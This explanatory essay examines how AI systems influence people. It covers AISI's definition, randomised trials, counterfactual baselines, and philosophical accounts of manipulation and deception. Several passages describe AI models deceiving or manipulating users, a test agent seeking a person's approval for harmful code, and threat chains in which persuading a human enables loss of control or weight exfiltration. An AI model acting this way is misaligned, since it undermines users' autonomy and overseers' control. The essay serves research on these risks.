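# Human influence by AI systems: what it is, and why other AI risks may depend on it

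## What does it mean for an AI system to influence a person?

In AI safety research, human influence means an AI system leading a person to do, believe or feel something they otherwise would not have. Anna Gausen (2025) gives this definition in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk that the research organisation FAR.AI put online on 1 December 2025. Gausen works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has studied the risks of advanced AI since November 2023 and has a research team that works only on human influence. Books, advertisements and other people influence us too, but a chatbot, unlike a book or an advertisement, replies to each person individually for as long as they want to continue.

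A chatbot is built around a model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of data to produce text, speech or images. This learning produces a long list of numbers, the model's weights, which determine how it responds to any input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Developers turn a model into an AI system by adding other software, such as a chat window, a memory of earlier conversations or a safety filter. An agent is an AI system that can also take actions over many steps with little supervision, for example by searching the web, running code or sending messages.

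### Doing, believing, feeling

A chatbot changes a person's action if they plan to drive to a wedding, ask it about the route, see a list of roadworks and take the train instead. It changes a belief if a tenant who had given up on a deposit reads in its answer that the landlord has to return it, and believes this, whether or not the answer is correct. A companion app changes a feeling if someone who talks to it every evening is sad on the day it is down, because they would not have felt that sadness without the app.

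Whether a chatbot has influenced someone depends on what they would otherwise have thought or done. If the wedding guest had already decided to take the train, the chatbot had no influence on the choice, however good its list of roadworks was. A chatbot that talks someone out of changing their mind has influenced them, even though an onlooker would see no change. The size of the effect depends on whether the comparison is with what the person would have done without any chatbot, with a search engine, or with a well-informed friend, and choosing between these is harder than it looks.

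Gausen uses the verb "convinces", but "leads" or "causes" fits the research better. Taken strictly, "convinces" is too narrow for her definition, which includes feelings, because a person can feel sad about an app without being convinced to. Her team also measures attachment to chatbots, which can grow without any argument.

### What the definition adds and what it drops

Seven months earlier, AISI had described its work on human influence in different words. In *Our Research Agenda*, published on 6 May 2025, it said the work concerned the risks of people using AI to "manipulate, persuade, deceive, or imperceptibly influence humans". It listed three things to study. The first was overt persuasion, deception and manipulation, which it described as deliberate attempts to reduce people's autonomy of thought or action. The second was para-social relationships, meaning one-sided emotional bonds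 with an AI system or a virtual character. The third was imperceptible influence, the subtle manipulation of people "for commercial or political ends".

AISI had already included feelings, but only in a minor role. It mentioned them under imperceptible influence, as one of the things a system might manipulate without the person noticing, and it treated emotional bonds as a weakness that leaves people open to manipulation. Under Gausen's definition, a changed feeling counts as influence even if it never leads to a purchase or a vote.

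The comparison with what would have happened is also new, and it matters more. "Manipulate" and "deceive" describe what a system does, so a careful reader might find cases by going through transcripts. But transcripts can't show whether a person did "something they otherwise would not have done", because that depends on how the system affected the person.

Gausen's definition requires neither harm nor intent, whereas AISI's agenda is about harm and partly about intent. In the agenda, AISI worried that AI systems might steer people "in undesirable ways", erode their autonomy and, at scale, cause social instability. The words "deliberate" and "ends" show the concern with intent. Gausen's definition also covers the wedding guest who caught the train in time and a person who misreads a clumsy sentence that nobody meant to be persuasive.

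For measurement, it seems right to leave intent and harm out of the definition. It is easier for an experiment to show that people changed than to show what a model intended, if "intended" is even the right word. Reasonable people will also disagree about whether a given change was bad for someone. For example, AISI's agenda included a plan to find out whether people who take a chatbot's advice about health, relationships or careers end up better or worse off. That research needs a definition of influence that allows for either result.

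This definition is broad. Nearly every useful answer influences somebody, so the finding that AI systems influence people is not in itself cause for alarm. We also need to know how much they influence people, in which direction and by what means. The definition does not provide criteria for distinguishing manipulation from honest persuasion or plain information, so those have to come from elsewhere.

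AISI's own work is similarly broad. Since September 2024, it has filed studies under "Human Influence" on whether people want chatbots to be more human-like, whether chatbots inform or misinform voters, how the phrasing of a question affects a model's tendency to flatter, and whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked. A 2026 AISI job advertisement for the team lists advice-giving alongside manipulation and deception. According to the advertisement, the team studies when, why and how AI systems influence people and, as a separate task, uses those findings to try to identify risks to people's agency and wellbeing.

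### Three capabilities

Gausen's team divides influence into three capabilities, meaning things a model can do, whether or not it does them on a given occasion. Deception is the ability to misinform users deliberately and strategically. Persuasion is the ability to convince users directly to adopt beliefs or take actions. Relationship-seeking is the ability to encourage users to treat the model as a social partner, for instance by mirroring their emotions.

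The word "deliberately" makes intent relevant again. A chatbot that gives the wrong date for an election because its training data contained the wrong date has influenced the voter who relies on it, but it has not deceived anyone in this sense. One way for a researcher to tell the difference is to build the intent into the experiment. In its agenda, AISI described a game in which a "detective" chats with a "target" and has to work out the target's gender. The target has instructions either to be honest or to deceive, and an AI system can play either the detective or the target. When the system is told to deceive, researchers don't have to guess why it makes false statements.

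Relationship-seeking is the least familiar of the three, and the definition leaves open what such behaviour looks like. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) includes human-like cues, such as humour, an expressed personality, simulated emotion and claims to have lived through things. It also includes building a relationship over time, in which the model gradually discloses more "about itself" and signals that it is invested in the user. For example, a model might say "I was nervous before my first interview too", a friendly remark that claims an experience the model never had.

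That sentence is both relationship-seeking and false. Gausen points out that the three capabilities often occur together. A system might lie to win a user over, or use rapport or what it has learned about the user to persuade them more effectively. For example, a companion app's user might mention lonely evenings and a tight budget. The app tells the user that it misses them when they are away. A week later, it recommends the paid subscription and mentions the lonely evenings. The first message builds the relationship, and is deceptive if the developer designed it to create a false impression. The second is persuasion, and any effect it has is stronger because of the first. An experiment that isolates one capability, as a clean experiment should, may therefore miss some of their combined effect.

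The three capabilities do not cover everything that falls under the definition, either. The chatbot that listed the roadworks answered a question without deceiving anyone, trying to make friends, or arguing for the train. The capabilities are better understood as the parts of influence that AISI has chosen to worry about.

### Why the definition calls for experiments

Most tests of AI models examine only the model's output. That is usually enough for a programming test, because the code either runs or it doesn't. Gausen argues that influence is different because it depends on the user, the length of the interaction and the setting. An argument may look persuasive but have no effect on a reader who already agreed with it. So automated tests can show that a model produces persuasive arguments, but not whether those arguments changed anyone's mind.

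Her team's preferred method is the randomised controlled trial, which medicine also uses to test new drugs. Researchers randomly assign people to different conditions and then compare the groups. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, temperament, prior opinions and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. If the groups are large and later differ by more than chance would explain, the condition is very probably the reason. Researchers can't observe what a particular person would have done under a different condition, so they use the other group as a substitute.

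The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows how this works for a feeling. They made five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when the conversations ended. Those with the relationship-seeking versions scored about six percentage points higher than those with the relationship-avoiding ones. Because participants did not choose their version, the difference can't be explained by lonely people preferring warm chatbots. However, the trial compared warm chatbots with cold ones, so it did not measure how much sadness a warm chatbot causes compared with having no chatbot.

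Gausen says nearly 100,000 people took part in her team's studies. About 3,500 were in the research on relationships and 16,000 in games of deception. Most of the rest took part in the work on persuasion, in which AISI tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues.

### The claims that influence is urgent and foundational

Gausen told researchers in AI alignment, who work on making AI systems behave as people intend, that human influence is "under-discussed and under-researched" in their field. She gave two reasons why that should change.

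The first claim is that the matter is urgent. She said that harms are already emerging, pointing to reported cases of suicide, fraud and conspiracy theories, but that the understanding of the causal links "is still quite immature". The cases can be serious enough to demand research now even if nobody yet knows how many of them an AI system caused.

The second reason is that influence is foundational. Safety researchers often analyse a possible catastrophe as a threat chain, a sequence of steps that must all succeed before the harm occurs. A step is foundational when several chains share it. Gausen named two chains that she said share the step of influencing a person. One ends in loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The other ends in the exfiltration of weights, where someone copies a model's weights out of the developer's computers without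 permission, or the model does so itself. The copy could then be run without the developer's safeguards, and the developer could not switch it off.

Gausen describes getting a human to do something in such chains as "a weak link or a critical juncture". A weak link is the step where the defence is easiest to overcome, while a critical juncture is a step where stopping the attacker would stop the harm. A flimsy back door is a weak link in a house's security, but a better lock on it won't keep a burglar out if the burglar can also climb through a window. The only door of a bank vault is a critical juncture, though it may be the strongest part of the building. If getting a human to do something is both in the chains Gausen has in mind, then research on persuasion and deception bears directly on some of the gravest risks from AI, and protecting people at that step would help against several of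 them.

At least one real case included a step of this kind. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an agent under test sought a real person's approval for harmful code as part of a larger task, and the person refused.

AISI had already expressed this idea before December 2025. Its agenda said, about the game with the detective and the target, that the behaviours it tests "form a critical link in the risk chain for loss of control". Those behaviours are acting in a human-like way, reading people's intentions and manipulating them strategically to reach a goal, which is much narrower than influence in general. The agenda also covers the exfiltration of weights, but under autonomous systems, and in AISI's example test the system must avoid being noticed by another language model rather than a person. AISI did expect its work on influence to inform research on cyber-attacks through social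 engineering, which means getting a person to hand over access, information or approval that helps an attacker.

Gausen's version is broader. It covers human influence in general, not just a particular set of deceptive behaviours, and it extends beyond loss of control to "lots of other risks", including the theft of weights. In the talk, she did not go through the steps that would lead to either loss of control or weight theft. Whether the claim holds depends on where in those steps a person stands between the system and the harm, and on whether the system or the thief could bypass that person.

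## Compared with what is a person's behaviour "changed"?

To say that an AI system got somebody to sign a petition, or to approve a piece of code, is to compare what the person did with what they would have done otherwise. Statisticians write this comparison with two potential outcomes. Take a person *i* and an outcome Y, such as signing a petition, and count signing as 1 and not signing as 0. Yᵢ(AI) is what the person does after talking to the AI. Yᵢ(baseline) is what the same person would do, over the same period, in whatever situation we choose for comparison. Then:

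influence on person *i* = Yᵢ(AI) − Yᵢ(baseline)

A result of 1 means the person signs only because of the AI, and −1 means the AI keeps them from signing. A result of 0 means the AI makes no difference, because the person would sign in both situations or in neither. For a belief or a feeling, Y can be a rating from 0 to 100.

Nobody can calculate how much talking to an AI changed a real person's behaviour, because at any given moment the person either talks to it or doesn't, and the other outcome stays hypothetical. Asking them what they would have done only produces a guess. Testing them twice doesn't work either, because someone who talked to the AI on Monday can't be tested on Tuesday as if they hadn't.

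People change their minds on their own, so a person's earlier opinion is an unreliable baseline. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) faced this problem in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, which studies programs that choose what a feed shows. They considered using users' initial preferences as the baseline but called this very crude. They proposed the "natural" shift in preferences instead, which they approximated by simulating a feed that picks items at random. In one of their simulations, users' preferences naturally drifted one way while the other recommenders pushed them the opposite way, so a before-and-after comparison would have understated those recommenders' effect.

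Randomised trials avoid the problem for groups. The average of the individual differences equals the average outcome with the AI minus the average outcome at baseline, and researchers can estimate each of those two averages from one of two randomly assigned groups. AISI measured political persuasion this way, comparing the average opinion after a persuasive conversation with the average opinion in a control group that had none. But an average doesn't show how many people changed, or which ones.

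### How many people signed because of the AI?

Suppose that 21% of people sign a petition without the AI and 40% sign with it. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap, 19.7 percentage points, for real petitions. In our example, the share of people who signed only because of the AI could be anything from 19% to 40%.

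To see why, sort people by what they would do in each of the two situations. There are four kinds of people, and the trial leaves open how many there are of each:

| Kind of person | Signs with the AI | Signs without it | Share if the AI put nobody off | Share if it put off as many as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs either way | Yes | Yes | 21% | 0% |
| Signs only because of the AI | Yes | No | 19% | 40% |
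| Put off by the AI | No | Yes | 0% | 21% |
| Never signs | No | No | 60% | 39% |

The 40% who sign with the AI are those who sign either way plus those who sign only because of it. The 21% who sign without it are those who sign either way plus those whom the AI would put off. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the people who sign either way:

19% = (share who sign only because of the AI) − (share put off by it)

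The share put off can't be negative, so at least 19% sign only because of the AI. At most 40% do, because they are all among the 40% who sign with the AI. Both of the right-hand columns in the table add up to the same trial results, 40% and 21%. A larger trial would measure those two numbers more precisely, but it still couldn't distinguish between the two columns.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, give the general rule for these bounds. The lower bound is the share who act with the treatment minus the share who act without it, or zero if the result is negative. The upper bound is the share who act with the treatment (here 40%) or the share who don't act without it (here 79%), whichever is smaller. Tian and Pearl also show that nobody can narrow these bounds without further assumptions.

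One such assumption is that the AI puts off nobody who would otherwise have signed, which makes the share exactly 19%. Jun and Lee (2025), in *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, call being put off "backlash" and warn that forceful or manipulative messages may provoke it. Research on AI deliberately tests such messages, so the assumption is harder to defend there. Still, the top of the range is hard to believe in this example, because the AI would have to put off everyone who was going to sign anyway and also persuade a separate 40% of the population.

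*Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) also derives narrower bounds, using characteristics that researchers have measured. Suppose half the participants already supported the petition's cause, and signing rose from 40% to 70% among them and from 2% to 10% among the rest. The overall rates are still 21% and 40%, but the upper bound is 60% for the supporters and 10% for the others, which averages to 35%.

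Even if we knew the exact share, we couldn't tell which people were in it. Someone who talked to the AI and then signed may have signed because of it or may have been going to sign anyway, and the record is the same in both cases. We can only give a probability. At least 19 of every 40 such signers signed because of the AI, so the probability that a randomly chosen signer did is between 47.5% and 100%. If there was no backlash, it is 47.5%. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often asked whether an exposure at least doubled a risk before holding someone responsible. Here signing rose only 1.9-fold, just short of that threshold.

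Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, point out that a persuasion figure also depends on which group it is a percentage of. Leaving out "preaching to the converted" means counting only the people who wouldn't have signed without the AI. It persuaded 19 of those 79, or 24%, if it put no one off signing. Dividing by the number who signed instead gives the 47.5%. So "the AI persuaded 19%", "24%" and "nearly half" can all describe the same trial, depending on the group each percentage refers to.

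### Choosing the baseline

The figure of 21% signing without the AI applies to a particular situation that the researchers chose, though the discussion so far has taken it for granted. Gausen's word "otherwise" does not specify that situation.

Imagine that Ruth talks to a chatbot about a petition to protect old trees, and signs it. Here is what she might have done under five baselines:

| Baseline | What Ruth would have done | Did the AI influence her? |
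|---|---|---|
| No conversation | Never heard of the petition | Yes |
| A chat with an AI about recycling, then the same invitation to sign | Declined | Yes |
| A leaflet with the chatbot's arguments | Signed | No |
| A web search | Found an article against the petition and declined | Yes |
| A volunteer at the door | Signed | No |

The conversation is the same in every row. The comparison with no conversation includes the effect of everything the chatbot brought, even the news that the petition existed. The comparison with the recycling chat excludes the effect of that news and of spending a few minutes with a friendly machine. Hackenburg and colleagues used this type of baseline, with topics such as recycling and antibiotics. The comparison with the leaflet shows what dialogue adds to the same arguments in print. The web search shows how much it matters that the chatbot, rather than Ruth,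 selected the material, and the volunteer shows whether the chatbot has more effect than a person would.

A trial at Google DeepMind shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) compared conversations with an AI to sets of cards that participants turned over and read. The cards, like the AI, were one-sided. In the health part, people chose between two invented food supplements, and the cards looked like reviews from a focus group. When the AI had a hidden goal but no explicit instruction to use manipulative techniques, it strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did, so its effect relative to the cards was negative. The trial had no group that received neither cards nor conversation, so this result doesn't show that the AI was unpersuasive. The cards worked unusually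 well in the health part, and Akbulut and colleagues say that this may partly explain why the AI did worse there than on finance or public policy.

In the policy part, the cards supposedly summarised top search results. They were still static text rather than a web search, since participants couldn't choose what to look up or leave the browser window. Someone free to search may come across the other side of the argument, which one-sided cards leave out by design.

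With a human baseline, a result near zero is easy to misread as no influence. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI systems in experiments are often at least as good as non-expert people at changing others' views. If the two are equally good, the difference is zero, even though both may have changed many minds. In that case, the AI's advantage is scale, because it can hold far more conversations than any group of volunteers.

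Baselines without any AI are also becoming harder to find. In a trial that compares a chatbot with "an ordinary web search", the volunteer may have prepared with a chatbot, and the search may return text that a model wrote. The trial could then be comparing one AI system with another.

Philosophers have a similar idea about causes in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of Suzy, who steals a coconut cake, eats it and falls ill because she is allergic to coconut. The theft made her ill if the alternative was leaving the shop with nothing, but not if the alternative was paying for the cake. On the view that Jonathan Schaffer and others defend, a causal claim is complete only when it has the form "this rather than that". The same seems right for AI influence. Someone deciding whether to release a chatbot should compare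 it with what people would use instead, while someone who wants to know what a conversation did to a user should compare it with no conversation. Either comparison is reasonable, but readers can't interpret a measured effect without knowing which one was used.

### Cases that strain the definition

Even with a baseline, asking whether a person would have behaved the same way otherwise doesn't always settle whether their behaviour was changed. The question is a counterfactual test, and philosophers have been looking for cases where such tests fail since David Lewis based a theory of causation on them in 1973.

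Suppose that at noon a chatbot talks Tom into resigning from his job. His sister had planned to ring him at six and would have talked him into it, but she hears the news and doesn't call. Tom would have resigned that day anyway, so comparing the end of the day with and without the chatbot gives it zero influence, even though it did all the persuading. This problem is called pre-emption. Lewis's reply was to make the comparison for each link in the chain of events instead of for the whole chain. By one o'clock the sister has dropped her plan, so Tom's resignation depends on his resolve at that point, and his resolve depends on the chatbot.

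That reply doesn't work if the sister has already posted a persuasive letter, which arrives the next morning. Whichever link we remove, the letter will still persuade Tom to resign. A common answer today is to hold fixed what the letter actually did. It persuaded nobody, because Tom had already resigned. If we hold that fixed and remove the chatbot, Tom stays in his job, so the chatbot was a cause. If we instead hold the chatbot's success fixed and remove the letter, Tom still resigns. Courts also blame the cause that took effect first and not the one it pre-empted, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on *Causation in the Law*.

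Lewis later tried another solution, which he called "influence". He asked whether changes to one event would alter whether, when and how another event happens. A different message from the chatbot might have changed the hour or tone of Tom's resignation, whereas a different letter would have changed nothing. Critics objected that this account counts too many things as causes. For example, if rain in December delayed a forest fire from January to February, the rain would count as a cause of the fire.

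Whether Gausen's definition needs amending here depends on what we use it for. If we want to know how much AI changes the world, zero is the right answer for Tom, but only if the comparison specifies a suitable time. Without the chatbot, he would still have had a job at five o'clock, but not by the next day. Timing also matters in trials that measure people twice. If the gap between the groups shrinks over a month, the AI's effect may have worn off, or friends and newspapers may have persuaded the control group. If we want to know who or what was responsible, the definition needs an extra clause that holds the backup fixed.

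Overdetermination is harder. Suppose two chatbots from different companies each give a voter a sufficient reason to stay at home on the same evening. The voter would still stay at home without either one, so the comparison implies that neither influenced them, which can't be a complete account. Lewis thought people have no clear judgement about such cases, so he set them aside. Others test each cause by imagining the other absent, and on that test both chatbots count as influences. Courts hold each wrongdoer liable when each act was enough to cause the harm. The general problem remains unsolved. Andreas and Guenther (2022) argue that even sophisticated counterfactual accounts fail in some scenarios, and propose an analysis that doesn't rest on such a test. For AI, the practical amendment is to compare the world with both systems to a world with neither. Otherwise, each system appears to have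 less influence as more systems push the same way.

An AI that keeps someone from changing their mind is influencing them under this definition, but the influence is hard to measure because the person's opinion is the same before and after. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) recommends measuring how strongly people hold a belief as well as which side they take, since people often become more or less sure without switching sides. This helps only if the scoring also accounts for people who hold steady. Akbulut and colleagues recorded whether people who already leaned the AI's way became more convinced. A person who stayed at 60 out of 100, when they would otherwise have slipped to 45, would count as "not strengthened" in either case, so this measure would miss the AI's effect.

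Effects on different people can also cancel out. If a chatbot wins over 10% of people and puts off another 10%, the average effect is zero, although it influenced a fifth of them. The definition still applies because it is about individuals, but the average misses this influence. Researchers can look for opposite effects in subgroups, such as people who already supported a cause and people who didn't. If the outcome is a rating, they can also check whether opinions are more spread out in the AI group than in the control group. This check doesn't work for a yes-or-no outcome like a signature, so opposite effects within a subgroup will stay hidden.

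Delegation fits the definition worst. Suppose a woman tells an AI agent to pick an energy supplier and switch her over, and she never looks at the choice. She ends up with a supplier she wouldn't have chosen, but the agent made the switch, and she may have no belief or feeling about it. She only handed over the decision, and the AI influenced that action only if something it did led her to delegate. Strictly, the definition leaves out the choice of supplier. Extending it to actions that a system takes in a person's name would also bring in much of automation, including a thermostat with an AI model in it. It seems better to treat delegation as the AI replacing a person's decision, and to count influence only where the person still does something.

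The case comes back in if the agent recommends a supplier and the woman clicks "approve", because she has then acted and we can ask whether she would have approved it otherwise. Her click doesn't necessarily remove responsibility from whatever came before it. In Anglo-American law, a later person's act can break the causal chain between an earlier act and a harm, but only if, among other conditions, the later person has a motive that the earlier one didn't supply. Someone who approves a step because an AI talked them into it doesn't meet that condition.

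### What "convinces" includes

Most of Gausen's definition requires only a cause, but her verb "convinces" suggests that the AI also gave the person reasons, which the person noticed and accepted.

On this narrow reading, influence includes Ruth's petition and Tom's resignation. It also includes someone who is convinced of a false claim. A person can be convinced by an argument without knowing its purpose. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, told their models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade participants.

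The causal reading also covers every influence that works without giving the person reasons. An AI assistant might list one hotel first, and a tired traveller might book it without thinking. An email filter might put a bank's fraud warning in the junk folder, and a man might then pay a false invoice that the warning would have stopped him from paying. The filter didn't convince him of anything, but it prevented him from seeing the warning that would have prevented the payment. Philosophers call this double prevention, and the law often treats it as causing the harm.

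Gausen's other definitions support the causal reading. She uses "convince" again to define persuasion, but not deception or relationship-seeking. If the word meant the same in her definitions of influence and persuasion, influence would be little more than persuasion, and the other two capabilities would count only when they helped to persuade someone. The narrow reading would also exclude much of what worries researchers most, such as manipulation, which Bengio, Clare and Prunkl describe as changing people's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or consent.

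The causal reading needs a limit. If an AI system that manages a power grid causes a blackout and a family goes to bed early, the system has led them to do something they otherwise wouldn't have done, but hardly anyone would study this as human influence. One workable limit is to count only effects that occur through the information that reaches a person or fails to reach them. This would include the hotel list and the missing fraud warning but exclude the family's early night.

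## How does influence differ from information, persuasion and manipulation?

An AI system can change someone's decision with a plain fact, an argument or a threat. Suppose Vera has a heart condition and plans to stay on tablets rather than have an operation. She talks to an AI system that advises on treatment, and afterwards she books the operation. If she wouldn't have booked it without that conversation, the AI has influenced her, regardless of how it changed her mind.

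The AI may have only answered her questions about the risks. This is information provision, supplying facts without trying to move the person towards a particular choice. Or it may have recommended the operation, shown her the trial it based its advice on and pointed out which patients did badly. This is rational persuasion, which uses honest reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject.

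If the AI brought up strokes in every message because frightened patients book sooner, that was manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, often without their awareness. If it falsely told her that the tablets had stopped working, as part of a plan to get her to book, that was deception as Gausen defines it. If an insurer's AI warned her that the insurer would stop paying for the tablets, that was coercion, which leaves a person with only one acceptable option.

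| | Does the AI aim to change her choice? | Are its claims true? | Is its method open? | Can she weigh and reject it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information provision | No | Yes, if it is accurate | Yes | Yes |
| Rational persuasion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manipulation | Usually | Sometimes | Often not | Less well than she otherwise could |
| Deception | Yes | Usually not | No | Not properly, because she is weighing something false |
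| Coercion | Yes | The threat may be real | Yes | She can weigh it but can't afford to reject it |

Deception gets a "usually not" for truth because a true statement can also mislead. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. Coercion worsens Vera's options but leaves her reasoning intact, since she understands the threat and gives in for a good reason.

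Researchers draw these boundaries differently. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats influence as the widest category and divides it into persuasion, coercion and exploitation (taking unjust advantage of someone's circumstances). It divides persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation, and counts deception as a special case of manipulation. AISI lists deception as a separate category alongside persuasion. Readers comparing "persuasion" results from two laboratories should therefore check whether each allowed lying.

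El-Sayed and colleagues' scheme doesn't include providing information, though this can also influence people, as the list of roadworks did. Real conversations also mix the categories. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who, in the same session, cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client about their body.

### What makes influence manipulative?

Manipulation is the hardest of these terms to define. Most people recognise guilt trips and gaslighting (making someone doubt their own judgement) as manipulation, but it is harder to say what such examples have in common. In *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026), Robert Noggle surveys the main proposed definitions and finds counterexamples to all of them.

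One influential proposal is that manipulation is hidden influence. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018) describe it as the covert subversion of someone's power to make decisions. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they add that online manipulators target and exploit weaknesses in how a person decides. This definition fits the AI that keeps mentioning strokes, as long as Vera doesn't notice the pattern. But suppose the AI asks her every morning whether she has booked yet and reminds her how disappointed her daughter will be. This still looks like manipulation, even though Vera knows exactly what the AI is doing.

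Some defenders of this view reply that the manipulator hides an intention, not the influence. That reply doesn't cover a teenager who nags for a new phone, because everyone in the house knows what the teenager wants. People can also be influenced through a weakness they know about. A gambler may know why the casino has no clocks and still stay too long.

Another idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this would cover a subliminal message that made people buy a drink without thinking, if such messages worked as well as they are reputed to. It wouldn't cover guilt trips, which people do think about. It also wouldn't cover a politician who uses biblical phrases in speeches so that religious voters will conclude that he shares their faith, because this depends on the voters' ability to reason.

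A looser version, on which manipulation brings something non-rational into a decision, includes too much. Few people would call it manipulative to wear a good suit to an interview, or to show a smoker graphic pictures of diseased lungs, even if the smoker learns nothing new from them. We could count some appeals to emotion as rational, but then we would have to say which ones, which is more or less the original question.

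The trickery account does better here. On this account, a manipulator gets someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, misplaced guilt or too much attention to something unimportant. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him unwarranted suspicions. An AI could manipulate Vera with accurate statements, by dwelling on a rare complication until she considers little else. But philosophers disagree about whether the state of mind has to be faulty in fact or by the manipulator's own standards. The test based on the manipulator's standards is hard to apply to an AI system, because it is unclear what standards the system has.

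Nagging and emotional blackmail are again counterexamples, since they needn't give anyone a mistaken view of anything. They fit better with the idea that manipulation is pressure that stops short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King gave a medical example in 1986. A doctor makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best choice, but takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Some manipulation involves no pressure, though. Iago puts none on Othello when he drops a handkerchief where it will arouse suspicion. Most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

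Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers most of the examples, but it doesn't explain why we use one word for both. Noggle's recent answer is that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery produces a faulty state of mind, and pressure makes people act against their better judgement. Others, including Shlomo Cohen, doubt that any strict definition exists. They think that cases resemble one another to varying degrees, with no sharp line around them. If they are right, researchers who count manipulative messages have to choose a boundary, and they could reasonably choose different ones.

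### Definitions written for AI

El-Sayed and colleagues call a system's output manipulative if it is likely to convince users to form, keep or change a belief, preference or behaviour by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, in a way that is likely to damage their decision-making.

Because the definition includes the word "likely", it covers attempts that fail, so manipulation in this sense isn't strictly a kind of influence. Vera might read a message full of talk about strokes and stay on her tablets. The message would still be manipulative, even though it didn't influence her. The advantage of this definition is that researchers can look for manipulation in transcripts, which they can't do for influence.

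Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind build on this definition and separate two kinds of harm. Process harm is the attack on a person's ability to deliberate. They think all manipulation involves it, so they use "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation succeeds and the new belief or behaviour is bad for the person. Cohen, by contrast, doesn't think manipulation is even typically bad. For example, he counts it as manipulation when someone uses non-rational means to put an insecure person at ease.

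Carroll and colleagues describe four properties that a definition of manipulation might include (incentive, intent, covertness and harm), but they don't propose a single definition. Suppose a developer trains Vera's AI with a reward for every operation patients book. The system then has an incentive to frighten patients if fear leads to bookings. It has intent, in a deliberately minimal sense, if it does something like reasoning or planning about how frightening them would increase bookings. Covertness is the degree to which Vera is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. On one proposal they discuss, the system harms Vera if she would have been better off overall without its action.

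The system can have some of these properties without the others. It may have an incentive to frighten patients but never learn in training that fear works. It may also covertly frighten Vera into an operation that saves her life.

The definition of manipulation in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* refers to consent as well as awareness, which helps to classify nagging. If Vera never agreed to daily reminders about her daughter's disappointment, they count as manipulation even though she sees through them. If she signed up for an app that nags her to take her tablets, the nagging doesn't count. People do pay to be nagged, for instance in weight-loss programmes.

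All of these definitions start from one system and one person. Some political philosophers study "automated influence" on a larger scale, where AI systems collect and analyse people's data and then target them with something intended to shape their behaviour, such as an advertisement or a recommended video. Each attempt may have little chance of changing a particular person's behaviour, but a shift of a few percentage points across a population can decide an election. These philosophers call this "stochastic manipulation" and think it usually does no grave wrong to any one person. They worry more about the power it gives to whoever runs the system.

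### Can a system manipulate without meaning to?

Many definitions of manipulation require an intent to influence someone. If they are right, Vera's AI can manipulate her only if software can have intentions.

The requirement looks questionable even for people. Marcia Baron argues that someone can manipulate without being aware of it, if they want a certain result and are reckless about how they get it. Kate Manne imagines Joan, who sends extravagant gifts to relatives who neglect her. The gifts make the relatives feel guilty, and Manne thinks Joan is manipulating them even though she doesn't consciously intend to. Small children also seem able to manipulate their parents long before they could form a complicated plan.

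A program that tries different notifications and keeps whichever ones sell the most could easily settle on messages that we would call manipulative if a marketing manager had written them. Noggle lists several possible responses. We could drop the requirement of intent, or keep it and say that the program manipulates nobody. We could also say that the program manipulates in a looser sense, or blame a careless designer.

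Carroll and colleagues see problems both with defining manipulation to require intent and with leaving intent out. If intent isn't required, a system that tries random actions during training and once happens to do something covert and harmful would count as manipulating, although this looks more like an accident. Requiring intent means researchers have to measure it, and they haven't agreed on how.

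Michael Klenk offers a way around the problem. On his account, manipulators don't care whether their method shows people good reasons for what they are to do. This fits AI systems rather well, because a system rewarded only for getting a booking has no training incentive to use good reasons over bad ones. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, points out that a system can also use manipulative means to pursue something desirable, such as healthier behaviour. The drawback is that his account may count a great many systems as manipulative, since developers often train chatbots to produce whatever answers people approve of.

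A test of behaviour seems more useful than a theory of machine minds to someone deciding whether to release a system. Carroll and colleagues suggest one, based on earlier work that defines an agent by whether it would act differently if its actions had different effects. Suppose developers change the simulated patients so that fear no longer makes them book, and the system switches to flattery and bookings recover. Its effect on patients is then not accidental. The test does not determine blame, and Carroll and colleagues insist that designers remain responsible for their systems, whatever we call the systems' behaviour.

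### Steering with true information

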